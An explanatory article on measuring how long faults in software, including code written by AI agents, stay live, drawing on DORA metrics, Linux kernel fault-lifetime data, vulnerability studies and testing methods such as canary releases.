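# Time to detection and rollback as measures of safety for agent-written code

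## What do time to detection and time to rollback measure?

Time to detection and time to rollback together measure how long a software mistake stays in effect. Time to detection runs from the moment a faulty change goes live until a person or an automatic check notices the fault. Time to rollback runs from then until the change is no longer running where it did harm. Engineers who operate large online services have long used measures like these to judge how they handle outages. The measures now matter for AI safety too, because AI agents, which plan, edit and submit code changes themselves, can produce changes faster than people can read them. A mistake that reviewers miss does damage for as long as it stays live.

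### How a change reaches users

Programmers keep a program's source code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every past state of the files. A commit records one change as the lines added and removed, with a name, a date and a short description. Because the system keeps the earlier state, a programmer can later make a new commit, called a revert, that undoes an old one.

On most teams, programmers propose a commit before adding it to the shared code that everyone on the project builds on. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, they do this by opening a pull request, which can contain one or more commits. Automated tests then run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague may also read the change, comment on it and ask for revisions, which is called code review. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges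 the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code. Both checks are optional unless the project enforces them.

Merging code does not affect users by itself. For a website, the team must also deploy the new version, which means installing it on the machines that serve users, known as "production". Some teams deploy within minutes of each merge, and others deploy in weekly batches. For programs that people install on their own machines, the project publishes numbered versions called releases, which users install when they choose. Many programs also contain packages of code from other projects, and everyone who takes code from a project is downstream of it.

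A revert changes only the source code. The fault continues to affect users until the team deploys the reverted code or rolls back, which means returning the running system to an earlier version or setting. If the team rolls back without reverting, the fault stays in the source and will go out again with the next deployment. Instead of reverting or rolling back, the team can fix forward, which means repairing the fault with a new change.

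### One faulty change, from merge to removal

Suppose an online shop changes how its website handles discount codes, and the change contains a fault that makes checkout fail for any customer who enters a code. The times below are invented.

| Event | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Monday 09:00 | The tests pass, because none of them uses a discount code |
| Deployed | Monday 10:00 | The new version starts serving customers |
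| First harm | Monday 16:00 | The shop emails out discount codes and checkouts begin to fail |
| Noticed | Tuesday 10:00 | A support worker reads the complaints and opens an incident |
| Traced to its cause | Tuesday 11:00 | An engineer identifies the change among the day's 30 merges |
| Reverted in the source | Tuesday 11:15 | A new commit undoes the change |
| Removed from running systems | Tuesday 11:45 | The shop deploys the reverted code |
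| Removed downstream | Three weeks later | The last of several other shops that use the same checkout package installs the corrected release |

Between 10:00 and 16:00 on Monday this was a latent fault, meaning it was live but had no effect anyone could have noticed. Six hours is short compared with the years that some faults have stayed live in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

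The shop took 25 hours to detect the fault counting from the merge, 24 from deployment and 18 from the first failed checkout, and published definitions do not agree on which starting point to use. Google's reliability engineers start at the first harm. *Know thy enemy*, Brown's guide to ranking the risks to an online service, defines time to detect as beginning when the risk "first manifests". Microsoft's Azure cloud service similarly starts counting when customers can first see the effect, even if its own monitoring missed it, according to *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter by an Azure engineering manager. Azure then splits the rest of the outage into the time to engage the right engineer and the time to fix, and the time to mitigate is the sum of all three intervals.

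Measures of recovery vary more, and some leave out detection. GitLab's *DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) metrics*, documentation from another code-hosting service, uses the median time an incident stayed open, which excludes the time before anyone knew of it. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, documentation for an open-source measuring tool, starts at deployment, so a deployment at 10:00 that causes an incident at 10:20, resolved at 11:00, has a recovery time of one hour. *Change Failure Detection*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, also counts from the failed deployment to the deployment that fixes it.

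Applied to the shop, these definitions give very different results:

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Brown and O'Reilly | First harm | Noticed | 18 h |
| Detection, counted from deployment | Deployed | Noticed | 24 h |
| Recovery, GitLab | Incident opened | Incident closed | 1 h 45 min |
| Time to mitigate, O'Reilly | First harm | Harm stopped | 19 h 45 min |
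| Recovery, Apache DevLake and Datadog | Deployed | Remedy deployed | 25 h 45 min |

The shop could truthfully report a recovery time of under two hours or of more than a day. Time to rollback has a separate value for each place the code runs, so none of these measures covers the other shops, where the faulty package may have kept running for three more weeks.

The end of the interval also has to be defined. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), another Google guide, counts the repair as finished when users are content again, even if nobody has fixed the root cause. GitLab (2023) separates mitigation from full recovery, when the system runs normally again. Sachto's end point is more useful for counting harm, because a rollback can stop the damage before anyone understands the fault.

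### The DORA measures

The best-known measures of this kind come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google that has surveyed software teams since 2014. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, gives the current definitions of all five. Two of them concern failures directly:

- Change fail rate (often "change failure rate") is the ratio of deployments that require immediate intervention afterwards, likely a rollback or an urgent fix.
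- Failed deployment recovery time is how long a team needs to recover after a deployment that called for such intervention.

A third measure, deployment rework rate, is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a production incident. The other two, change lead time and deployment frequency, measure speed.

Until 2023, DORA called recovery time "mean time to recover" and did not distinguish failures caused by a software change from outside events such as a data centre outage. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, gives this as the reason DORA renamed the measure and narrowed its definition. The narrower measure is more useful here because a rollback can only remove faults that a change introduced.

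However, the definition counts only failures that require "immediate intervention", so a team that applies it strictly will record a deployment as a success even if it introduced a fault that went unnoticed for eight months. The eventual repair may show up in the rework rate, but that rate doesn't show how long the fault was live. The DORA measures suit failures that appear soon after a deployment but are of little use for latent faults.

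DORA's data are also coarse. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents estimate how long it "generally" takes to restore service after a change has degraded it, choosing from bands between less than an hour and more than six months. The shop's outage falls in the band "less than one day" if it is counted from the first failed checkout, but between a day and a week if it is counted from deployment, as in Apache DevLake. Under DevLake's benchmarks, the shop would be a high performer by the first count and a medium performer by the second.

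### A simple model of harm

The rest of the discussion uses one formula for the harm that a single fault does:

**harm = harm per hour while live × (time to detection + time to rollback) + harm that rollback does not undo**

The last term covers irreversible effects, such as a deleted record or a leaked password. The harm per hour is an average over the whole period that the code was live, including hours without harm. The choice of starting point doesn't change the total, as long as the rate and the time are both measured from that point. If the shop lost 20 orders an hour from 16:00 on Monday, it lost 395 in all. Averaged over the full 25¾ hours since deployment, the loss is about 15 orders an hour, and the total is the same.

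Brown estimates the yearly loss from a risk with a similar, earlier formula from Google: (time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × the percentage of users affected. The result is in minutes of outage, which reliability engineers compare with the downtime allowed for the service in a year. Brown's formula includes how often the failure happens, which the single-fault formula above leaves out, and has no term for lasting damage. Brown warns against treating the result as precise, since the inputs are often guesses and need only be right to within a factor of ten.

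An invented example shows how much detection and rollback times can matter. Two services each deploy 1,000 times a year, and every fault spoils 10 orders an hour. Service A has 40 faults a year. Its monitoring detects each one in 15 minutes, and the team rolls it back in another 15. Service B has one fault in the year. Nobody notices it for 30 days, and it then takes an hour to remove.

| | Service A | Service B |
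|---|---|---|
| Faulty deployments | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Hours live, per fault | 0.5 | 721 |
| Orders spoiled in the year | 40 × 10 × 0.5 = 200 | 1 × 10 × 721 = 7,210 |

Service A fails 40 times as often as service B but does about one thirty-sixth of the harm. For service B, cutting the rollback time from an hour to a minute would save only about 10 orders, while halving the time to detection would save 3,600. If one company ran both services, its median fault would have been live for half an hour, even though a single, much longer fault caused 97% of the damage. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič that uses simulated incidents, found that mean recovery times are also poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

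The comparison depends on the last term of the formula, which the example set to zero. If each of service A's faults also did lasting damage worth more than about 175 orders, service A would be the worse of the two, however quickly its team rolled back. The model also simplifies by treating harm per hour as steady. A security hole may do no harm for a year and then a great deal in one afternoon once an attacker finds it, so low average harm so far is weak evidence that a latent fault will do little harm.

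### Why agents raise the question now

Code review before the merge reduces the number of faults that go live, and detection and rollback limit the damage from each remaining fault. When people wrote the code, the number of reviewers grew roughly in step with the number of changes, but agents have weakened that relationship.

The broadest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its platform. Rojas (2026) reports the main figures in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests that people and agents opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub treats the 40% share as a minimum because it counts only agents that it can detect. The share is of pull requests, not lines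 of code, and not all of those pull requests were merged.

Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents through public data, found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. The *Agent leaderboard* (2026) from Greptile, which sells automated code review, reports that the share with evidence of complete AI authorship rose from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026.

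Figures for AI's share of code, as opposed to pull requests, come mainly from companies' statements about themselves. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into production at Anthropic, its developer, as of May 2026. The share looks lower elsewhere. In a survey by the analytics vendor DX, developers at more than 500 organisations put it at about 30% in early 2026. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cautions that such percentages depend heavily on what they include, for instance scripts that are run once and thrown away.

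Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and used the different dates to separate the tools' effect from general trends. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding productivity rose, but the wait for review kept part of the gain from reaching the firms' output.

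The number of changes that now skip review is much less certain. A widely repeated figure, a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review, comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, and its report recommends that kind of monitoring. The data are activity records from 22,000 developers over two years. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest, and it published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use.

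The 31.3% is a relative rise, and Faros gives no starting level, so the unreviewed share of merges could have risen from 10% to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%. Faros also describes the finding both as "more" pull requests and as a higher rate. If the 31.3% is a rise in number, the unreviewed share grew by only about 13%, because the same developers merged 16.2% more pull requests in total. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in these data, so the finding mostly concerns people working with AI assistance.

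Amplifying's *Coding Agents* sampled agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (GitHub's form of bookmark). Of 230 merged in May and early June 2026, 44.3% had no recorded human review. Of 268 merged from mid-July to mid-August, 54.5% had none. These samples are small, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and other agents may have reviewed some of the changes that had no human review.

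The available evidence does not establish whether those changes fail more often. Google Cloud (2025), announcing that year's DORA survey, reported that teams using more AI still had less stable software delivery, but this is a correlation among survey answers. paddo (2026), in the software blog *The Rollback Is the Product*, points out that the Faros data do not link individual changes, reviewed or unreviewed, to later failures. For now, the case for watching detection and rollback therefore rests on the shortage of reviewers and the arithmetic of the harm model, not on proof that skipped reviews have caused the incidents.

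## How long do faults stay in large code bases?

Most known faults in large code bases last months, but a minority last many years. The best evidence comes from the Linux kernel, because its developers record which earlier commit caused the fault they are repairing. In the repair's commit message, they add a line that begins with "Fixes:" and identifies the faulty commit. The time between the two commits is how long the fault lasted.

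*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) did this for the kernel's whole Git history, from April 2005 to January 2026. Qu's script collected every commit with the tag, found the commit that the tag named, and took the time between them as the fault's lifetime. It sorted the faults by subsystem using file paths, and by type using keywords in the descriptions. It found 125,183 pairs of fault and fix, of which 123,696 had usable dates.

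A lifetime in this sense is close to the time to detection, but it also includes the time someone took to write the repair after noticing the fault. It starts when a programmer writes the faulty change, which may be weeks before any user runs it, and ends when someone repairs the source code, although many machines will go on running the old version.

### Lifetimes in the Linux kernel

Faults in Qu's data lasted a mean of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years. About 57% lasted less than a year, 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% lasted more than ten. The longest-lived fault, in the code for configuring network cards, lasted 20.7 years. The Git history goes back only 20.7 years, so that fault may be older.

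The gap between mean and median matters because, in the harm model, damage grows with the time a fault stays live. The 13.5% of faults that lasted over five years account for at least 42% of the total time faults spent in the kernel, while the 57% that lasted under a year account for at most 27%.

Lifetimes also vary by subsystem. Faults in drivers for CAN, a network used inside vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, and those in SCTP, a niche network protocol, lasted 4.0 years. USB faults lasted 3.5 years and graphics faults 1.4. Qu suggests that little-used protocols get less testing, while graphics code benefits from automated tests that feed it random inputs.

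The type of fault seems to matter too:

| Type | What goes wrong | Faults | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | The result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first | 1,188 | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Integer overflow | A number grows too large for the space reserved for it | 298 | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Use-after-free | Code goes on using memory that it has already given up | 2,963 | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
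| Memory leak | Code never gives up memory that it has finished with | 2,846 | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Deadlock | Two operations wait for each other forever | 1,683 | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Null dereference | Code follows a pointer that leads nowhere | 4,931 | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |

Race conditions plausibly last a long time because triggering one may require timing that occurs once in a million runs. But the keyword method leaves most faults unlabelled. The eight types that Qu lists cover about 13% of the data, and each has a higher mean lifetime than the data as a whole, so the labelled faults are not a typical sample.

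### A leak that lasted 19 years

One of the oldest faults in Qu's data shows how a mistake can survive in code that runs constantly. Netfilter, the kernel's firewall code, keeps a table of current network connections. Each entry has a reference count, which is the number of pieces of code using that entry. The kernel frees the entry's memory only when the count falls to zero.

The fault affected programs that ask for a listing of the table:

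1. The kernel sends the listing in batches. When a batch is full, the kernel saves its place by marking the entry where it stopped, and raises that entry's count by one so that the entry can't disappear in the meantime.
2. The next batch starts from the marked entry. Once the kernel no longer needs the marker, it lowers the count by one.
3. Occasionally the next batch stops at the very same entry. The kernel then raises the count a second time but still lowers it only once.
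4. The count can no longer reach zero, so the kernel never frees the entry.

Until August 2006, the code had an extra step that lowered the count when a batch reached the marked entry again. Patrick McHardy removed this step to fix a deadlock, but removing it introduced another fault.

A few leaked entries do no visible harm until the system shuts down a container, an isolated environment with its own network settings. The kernel then waits for every entry's count to reach zero, which never happens, so the shutdown hangs forever. Containers became common only in the 2010s, so the fault could do more harm after that than when it was new.

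Florian Westphal fixed the leak in August 2025 by making the kernel check whether it had already marked the entry. To reproduce the fault, he had to run a particular stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes. According to Qu, the fault stayed in the kernel for 19 years because nobody had run that sequence before.

Qu trained a model called VulnBERT to detect faulty commits when they are submitted. It rates the 2006 commit as 72% likely to be faulty because the commit removed a step that lowers the count but kept the step that raises it. In a test on commits from 2024, the model flagged 92.2% of the faulty ones and 1.2% of the sound ones. The published precision implies that about half the test commits were faulty. Faulty commits are rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

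### Before and after release

Many of the short-lived faults in the kernel's records never reached ordinary users. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, counted the tagged fixes in version 6.0 of the kernel, released that year. Of 2,784 commits with the tag, 2,112 repaired faults from earlier releases. The other 672, or 24%, repaired faults that arose during 6.0's development and never appeared in a release.

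In *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, Derek Jones treats the two periods separately. He used a data set of 90,760 fixes to 63 kernel versions and assigned each mistake to the release in which it first appeared. Before a release, developers make most of the fixes in the first few days of the roughly 80-day cycle, and the daily number then falls.

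After the release, far more people run the code and the pattern changes. Averaged over 53 releases, 42% of the post-release fixes came within 200 days and 58% came later. From day 200 onward, the running total follows a simple curve:

**total fixes ≈ constant × (days since release)^0.34**

This is close to a cube root, so doubling the number of fixes takes nearly eight times as long. A release with 420 fixes after 200 days would have about 530 after 400 days and would reach 1,000 only after seven years. Because the curve never levels off, the average lifetime of a release's known faults keeps rising as long as people keep counting fixes.

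These results are reasonably consistent. If 24% of faults never reach a release and developers fix 42% of the rest within 200 days of release, about 56% are gone by then. Qu's figure for the first year is 57%.

These records omit faults that disappeared before anyone noticed them. As Jones points out, developers remove many faults by deleting or rewriting the code around them. Such a fault may have been live for years, but it has no fix, so it has no recorded lifetime.

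### Regressions and features that never worked

A long-lived fault may be a regression, or it may have been present since the feature was introduced. The netfilter leak was a regression, because the older code had released its entries correctly. A fault as old as its feature doesn't break anything that worked before.

The "Fixes:" tag does not distinguish between them, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Corbet's article. Corbet's list of the most frequently repaired commits suggests that features faulty from the start are common. Apart from the commit that began the Git history, the top entry, with 70 later fixes, is a new driver for a family of network adapters. Most of the others also added a large driver or subsystem in one step. Another commenter noted that developers often build a new driver in a separate repository and then add it to the kernel as a single commit, so the fixes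 for every early mistake refer to that commit.

Suppose a new driver mishandles one rare model of network card, and the first owner of that card reports the fault after four years. Meanwhile, an optimisation breaks a driver that thousands of people use, and they complain within a week. The average lifetime of the two faults is about two years, which is far from both. Reverting the optimisation restores a driver that worked, but reverting the commit that added the new driver takes it away from everyone whose card it handles correctly.

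The tags also cover trivial matters. One kernel developer wrote under Corbet's article that he adds them even to corrections of spelling.

### Why the averages mislead

Qu's figures by year seem to show a dramatic improvement:

| Year the fault entered the kernel | Found within a year | Mean lifetime | Faults in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 years | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 years | 3,991 |
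| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 years | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 years | 11,090 |

Qu warns that the fall in the mean lifetime of faults is partly an illusion. Much of the rise in the share of faults found within a year is also an illusion, though Qu treats it as real progress, probably due to better tools.

The tag did not exist in 2010. According to Corbet, the first commit to use its current form, the only one Qu's script recognises, dates from October 2013. Even a fault from the last day of 2010 was about two and three-quarter years old by then. If developers had found 90% of that year's faults within a month, the table would still show 0%, because those repairs carry no tag. The 0% results from how developers kept records and doesn't measure how quickly they found faults. The missing early repairs also inflate the mean of 9.9 years.

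The same problem affects later years to a lesser degree, since developers took up the tag gradually. Over the whole history, only about 28% of the roughly 448,000 commits that mention a fix have a proper tag. Qu thinks the tagged faults tend to be the more serious ones, but it isn't clear whether those last longer or shorter than the rest. The Shape of Code also found that the rate of fixes in the first 200 days rose sevenfold after version 3.14. The habit of tagging may explain part of that rise, since version 3.14 came only two releases after the tag's first use.

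**Recent faults cannot yet have long lifetimes.** Statisticians call this right-censoring: the observation stops before some of the events have happened. Imagine a project that introduces 100 faults every year and never gets any better at finding them. It finds 40 after six months, 20 after two and a half years and 40 after ten years. In 2026 a researcher compares the faults of two years:

| Faults from | Found by 2026 | Apparent mean lifetime | Apparent share found within a year |
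|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 4.7 years | 40% |
| 2022 | 60 | 1.2 years | 67% |

Both measures have improved a great deal although nothing has changed in the project. The share found within a year rises because its denominator contains only the faults found so far. Qu's 69% for 2022 will fall as developers find more faults from that year. A fairer comparison would give each year the same window, for example by counting only the faults fixed within three years and calculating the share of those that took less than one year.

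Medical researchers correct for censoring by counting the patients who are still alive at the end of a study. Researchers who study software faults cannot do the same, because nobody knows how many faults are still hidden. The same limit applies to code from AI agents, most of which is too new to contain any old faults.

**A single year's fixes can overrepresent old faults.** Qu first looked only at the 9,876 fixes from 2025. The faults they fixed had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for the full history, and 19.4% had lasted over five years, compared with 13.5%. Qu attributes this to developers working through a backlog in 2025.

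Suppose a project introduces 100 faults a year, fixes 90 of them after about three months and misses ten. After ten years, 100 faults remain hidden. In the eleventh year a new tool finds half of them. Old faults then make up 50 of that year's 140 fixes, or 36%, but only 5% of all fixes since the project began.

The full history is distorted in the opposite direction. The Git record starts in April 2005, so a fix from 2014 can't show a lifetime of ten years or more. The figure of 2.1 years is therefore not simply a correction of 2.8. The choice of sample makes a large difference for networking code, where the mean is 5.2 years in the 2025 fixes and 2.9 in the full history, but no difference for graphics code.

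**A fault can have more than one fix.** In January 2020 a developer added a netfilter feature that failed to check certain lengths. Another developer added a check in January 2024, though they had not been able to cause a crash. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check, and a second repair followed. The record shows a fault that lasted five years if the second repair's tag names the 2020 commit, but a new fault that lasted one year if it names the incomplete repair.

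These traps also affect Corbet's 2022 comparison of how fast kernel developers fix faults and how fast they add them. For each release, Corbet compared the number of older faults it fixed with the number of faults that later fixes traced back to it. Fixes outnumbered new faults from version 5.1 on. Corbet stressed that the counts of new faults for recent releases were bound to be too low, but the counts for older releases had settled at about 1,200 to 1,400 each. If newer releases also settled at that level, fixes would still have overtaken new faults in the early 5.x versions, and the backlog would be shrinking. Corbet offered this as an optimistic reading and added that more diligent tagging could explain part of the effect. By then, developers had made 355 fixes to the commit that began the Git history, all for faults from before April 2005.

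### Security flaws in other projects

Outside the kernel, the most thorough measurements are of vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, across 11 open-source projects.

Most projects don't record which commit introduced a flaw, so the researchers estimated the date. For each repair, they looked up when programmers had last changed the affected lines and took a weighted average of those dates. They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, where it overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days. An earlier method, which took the most recent of the candidate dates, underestimated it by 347 days. The researchers' estimates for individual flaws were often off by more than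 two years, so only the averages are reliable.

| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of the Chrome browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (a network analysis tool) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

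*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* covers 3,663 known vulnerabilities and gives a lower figure. Half of them stayed in the code for at least 511 days, or 1.4 years. Because Chromium and Tcpdump differ fourfold, any overall average depends heavily on which projects a researcher includes.

Kernel vulnerabilities lasted more than twice as long as kernel faults in general did in Qu's data. This may be partly because projects often don't give CVE entries to flaws they fix before release, which removes many short lifetimes from the data. A vulnerability also may not disrupt normal use, in which case users have nothing to report.

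Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of discovery stays constant. The mean lifetime is 4.1 years, so a vulnerability that is still in the code has about a 22% chance of being removed in the next year, whether it is one year old or eight. The median of an exponential distribution is 69% of the mean, and in their data it is 72%. In Qu's data for kernel faults it is only 33%, so the chance of discovery there is high at first and then drops. This is probably because normal use soon exposes the faults that break something, and the rest are found only through a rare condition or a deliberate search.

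The two studies disagree about whether a fault's type affects how long it stays. Alexopoulos and colleagues also saw differences between types when they pooled all the projects, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Pooling can create a difference between types that doesn't exist within any single project. Suppose one project finds every flaw in two years and another finds every flaw in eight. If 90% of one type of flaw is in the fast project and 90% of another type is in the slow one, the averages are 2.6 and 7.4 years, although type made no difference in either project.

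Differences between projects can't fully explain the 5.1 years Qu reports for race conditions, since all of Qu's data come from a single project. The sample is also too large for chance to be a good explanation. But the kernel's subsystems differ from each other much as separate projects do, and Qu did not compare fault types within each subsystem. Some of the race conditions may also be theoretical, found by reading the code. It is reasonable to expect race conditions to last longer than other faults, but how much longer is uncertain.

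Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought it more likely that projects were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them than that projects were introducing fewer, leaving mostly old ones to find. If projects were introducing fewer, the share of young flaws among the fixes should have shrunk and the distribution of ages should have changed shape, but it stayed exponential. In Chromium and some other projects, however, the age of the fixed flaws rose more slowly than the age of the code as a whole, which suggests that the oldest code was becoming safer.

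### Old faults found by AI in 2026

Qu's data end in January 2026, just before AI systems began to find old vulnerabilities in large numbers. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described flaws found by a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

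Similar finds came from other models and methods. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini used Anthropic's ordinary coding agent to find several kernel flaws that attackers could exploit over a network. OpenAI's Daybreak programme found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to The Hacker News (2026). These ages are the extremes from a large number of finds, so they don't show how long a fault usually lasts.

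The number of faults now being found is better evidence of a large backlog. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, all of which let a user with limited rights gain more control of the machine, and drafted a repair for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that CVE entries per kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 within a few releases, and that AI tools found most of the recent ones. The great majority are minor or affect obsolete drivers. Kernel maintainers used to get two or three security reports a week and now get five to ten a day.

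Some old flaws are serious. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, which a security company's AI system found in July. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could take full control of it in about five seconds, and the attack worked 97% of the time. AI search shortens the time to detection for defenders, but attackers can also use it on the same public code.

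These discoveries will probably raise the average age of the faults that developers fix, even as the software gets safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing, the automated testing with random inputs that became widespread around 2016, to affect the average age in two phases. It would first uncover many old flaws and raise the average. Once those were gone, it would catch new flaws early and lower the average. They found neither the rise nor the fall in the kernel's vulnerabilities. One of their explanations is that testers kept inventing new techniques, each of which uncovered more old flaws, so the first phase never ended. AI search could have the same effect for as long as the models keep improving.

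The invented project with a backlog of 100 faults shows how misleading the average can be. For ten years, the faults it fixed were three months old on average, because the old faults were still hidden. In the year the new tool found 50 of them, the average jumped to about two years. If the project then stopped using the tool, the average would drop back to three months, with 50 old faults still in the code and ten more added to the backlog every year.

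## What decides how quickly a fault is noticed?

People notice a fault only after the faulty code has run under the conditions in which it fails. The result must also look abnormal to someone who is paying attention. The online shop missed its discount-code fault because no test triggered it and the first complaints went unread overnight.

Between writing a change and living with it for years, a team has several chances to catch a fault:

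| Where | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before merging | Failures that someone foresaw and wrote a test for | Anything without a test, and failures in distant code that the team did not test |
| Tests after merging | The same kinds of failure, in all the code that depends on the change | Anything without a test |
| Canary release (giving the new version to a small share of users first) | Failures that real use triggers often | Rare failures, and those that need full load or a particular date |
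| Production monitoring | Changes in whatever the team measures, such as errors, speed and memory use | Wrong results that look normal, and effects smaller than the usual variation |
| User reports | Anything that bothers somebody enough to complain | Faults with no visible effect, and those that users blame on something else |
| Later audits and fuzzing | Faults that no user has triggered yet | For audits, whatever the reader overlooks; for fuzzing, failures that depend on timing or don't cause a crash |

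If the team waits for test results before deploying, a fault that the tests catch does users no harm. Canaries, monitoring and user reports can detect a fault only after users start running the faulty version.

### Tests before and after merging

A small project can run all its tests on every change, but Google cannot, because its engineers share one enormous repository and a change to a common component can break tests in many other projects. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company deals with this. Google's central testing system, launched in 2009, originally ran every affected test on every change, but by 2012 it was running short of machines.

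Google now runs a limited set of tests before a merge and the full set afterwards, in batches. When enough machines are free, the system picks one recent version of the code and runs every test that any change since the last batch could have affected. A test affected by 300 of those changes runs once instead of 300 times. Because the tests all run on the same version, they can also share much of the work of building the program.

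Testing changes in batches causes delays. When a change breaks a test, the test starts to fail one to two hours after the merge. The failure doesn't show which change in the batch caused it, so another program has to find out. An automatic revert may then take 30 minutes to several hours. In all, four hours or more can pass before the developer hears of the failure or the system undoes the change.

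To shorten the first step, Google added what it calls speculative cycles, which run between the full batches:

1. About every 20 minutes, the system picks a recent version of the code and lists the tests whose results could have changed.
2. A machine learning model scores each test on how likely it is to have just started failing.
3. The system runs only the tests with the highest scores.

The full batches still run, so the next one catches any broken test the model skips. Kondareddy and colleagues evaluated the design on three months of Google's production data, which covered 120 billion pairings of a test with a test cycle and about 20,000 distinct breakages. When the system ran a quarter of the possible tests, the model found 85% of the breakages. The median time to detect a new breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37.

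The 70-minute saving applies only to detection, so if the later steps take as long as before, a four-hour cycle still lasts nearly three hours. Google also uses the results of the full batches to decide when to start releasing a program, so a slow test mostly affects other developers rather than users. When their tests fail, those developers have to work out whether their own change or somebody else's caused the failure, and releases have to wait.

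More agent-written code would add to the testing load. Even before agents were common, Google's demand for testing would have grown by more than 10% a year without efforts to limit it. If the number of changes grows faster than the number of machines, each batch will contain more changes and the wait between batches will get longer.

### How long a canary has to run

A canary release exposes a new version to real requests, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Its weakness is that it handles only a small part of the traffic. If a fault makes a share *p* of requests fail, the chance that it shows up at least once in *n* requests is:

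**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

Suppose a fault hits one request in 100,000, and the canary serves 10 requests a second. A failure then occurs once every 10,000 seconds on average, or about every 2.8 hours. The fault may well take longer than that to appear:

| Canary runs for | Requests served | Chance that the fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 30% |
| 2.8 hours | 100,000 | 63% |
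| 8.3 hours | 300,000 | 95% |
| 12.8 hours | 460,000 | 99% |

A team that watches its canary for an hour will therefore miss this fault more than two-thirds of the time. If the whole service handles 1,000 requests a second, the fault will appear within a couple of minutes of full release, but it will spoil 36 requests an hour until someone removes it.

A larger canary reveals faults sooner. At 100 requests a second, the 95% point comes after 50 minutes instead of 8.3 hours. The expected number of spoiled requests by then is three in both cases, because the canary has served the same number of requests. For rare faults, a larger canary therefore does users no extra harm. But if a fault breaks every request, the larger canary spoils ten times as many in the minutes before the team reacts. Starting small and expanding in stages is one way to limit that damage and still find rare faults sooner.

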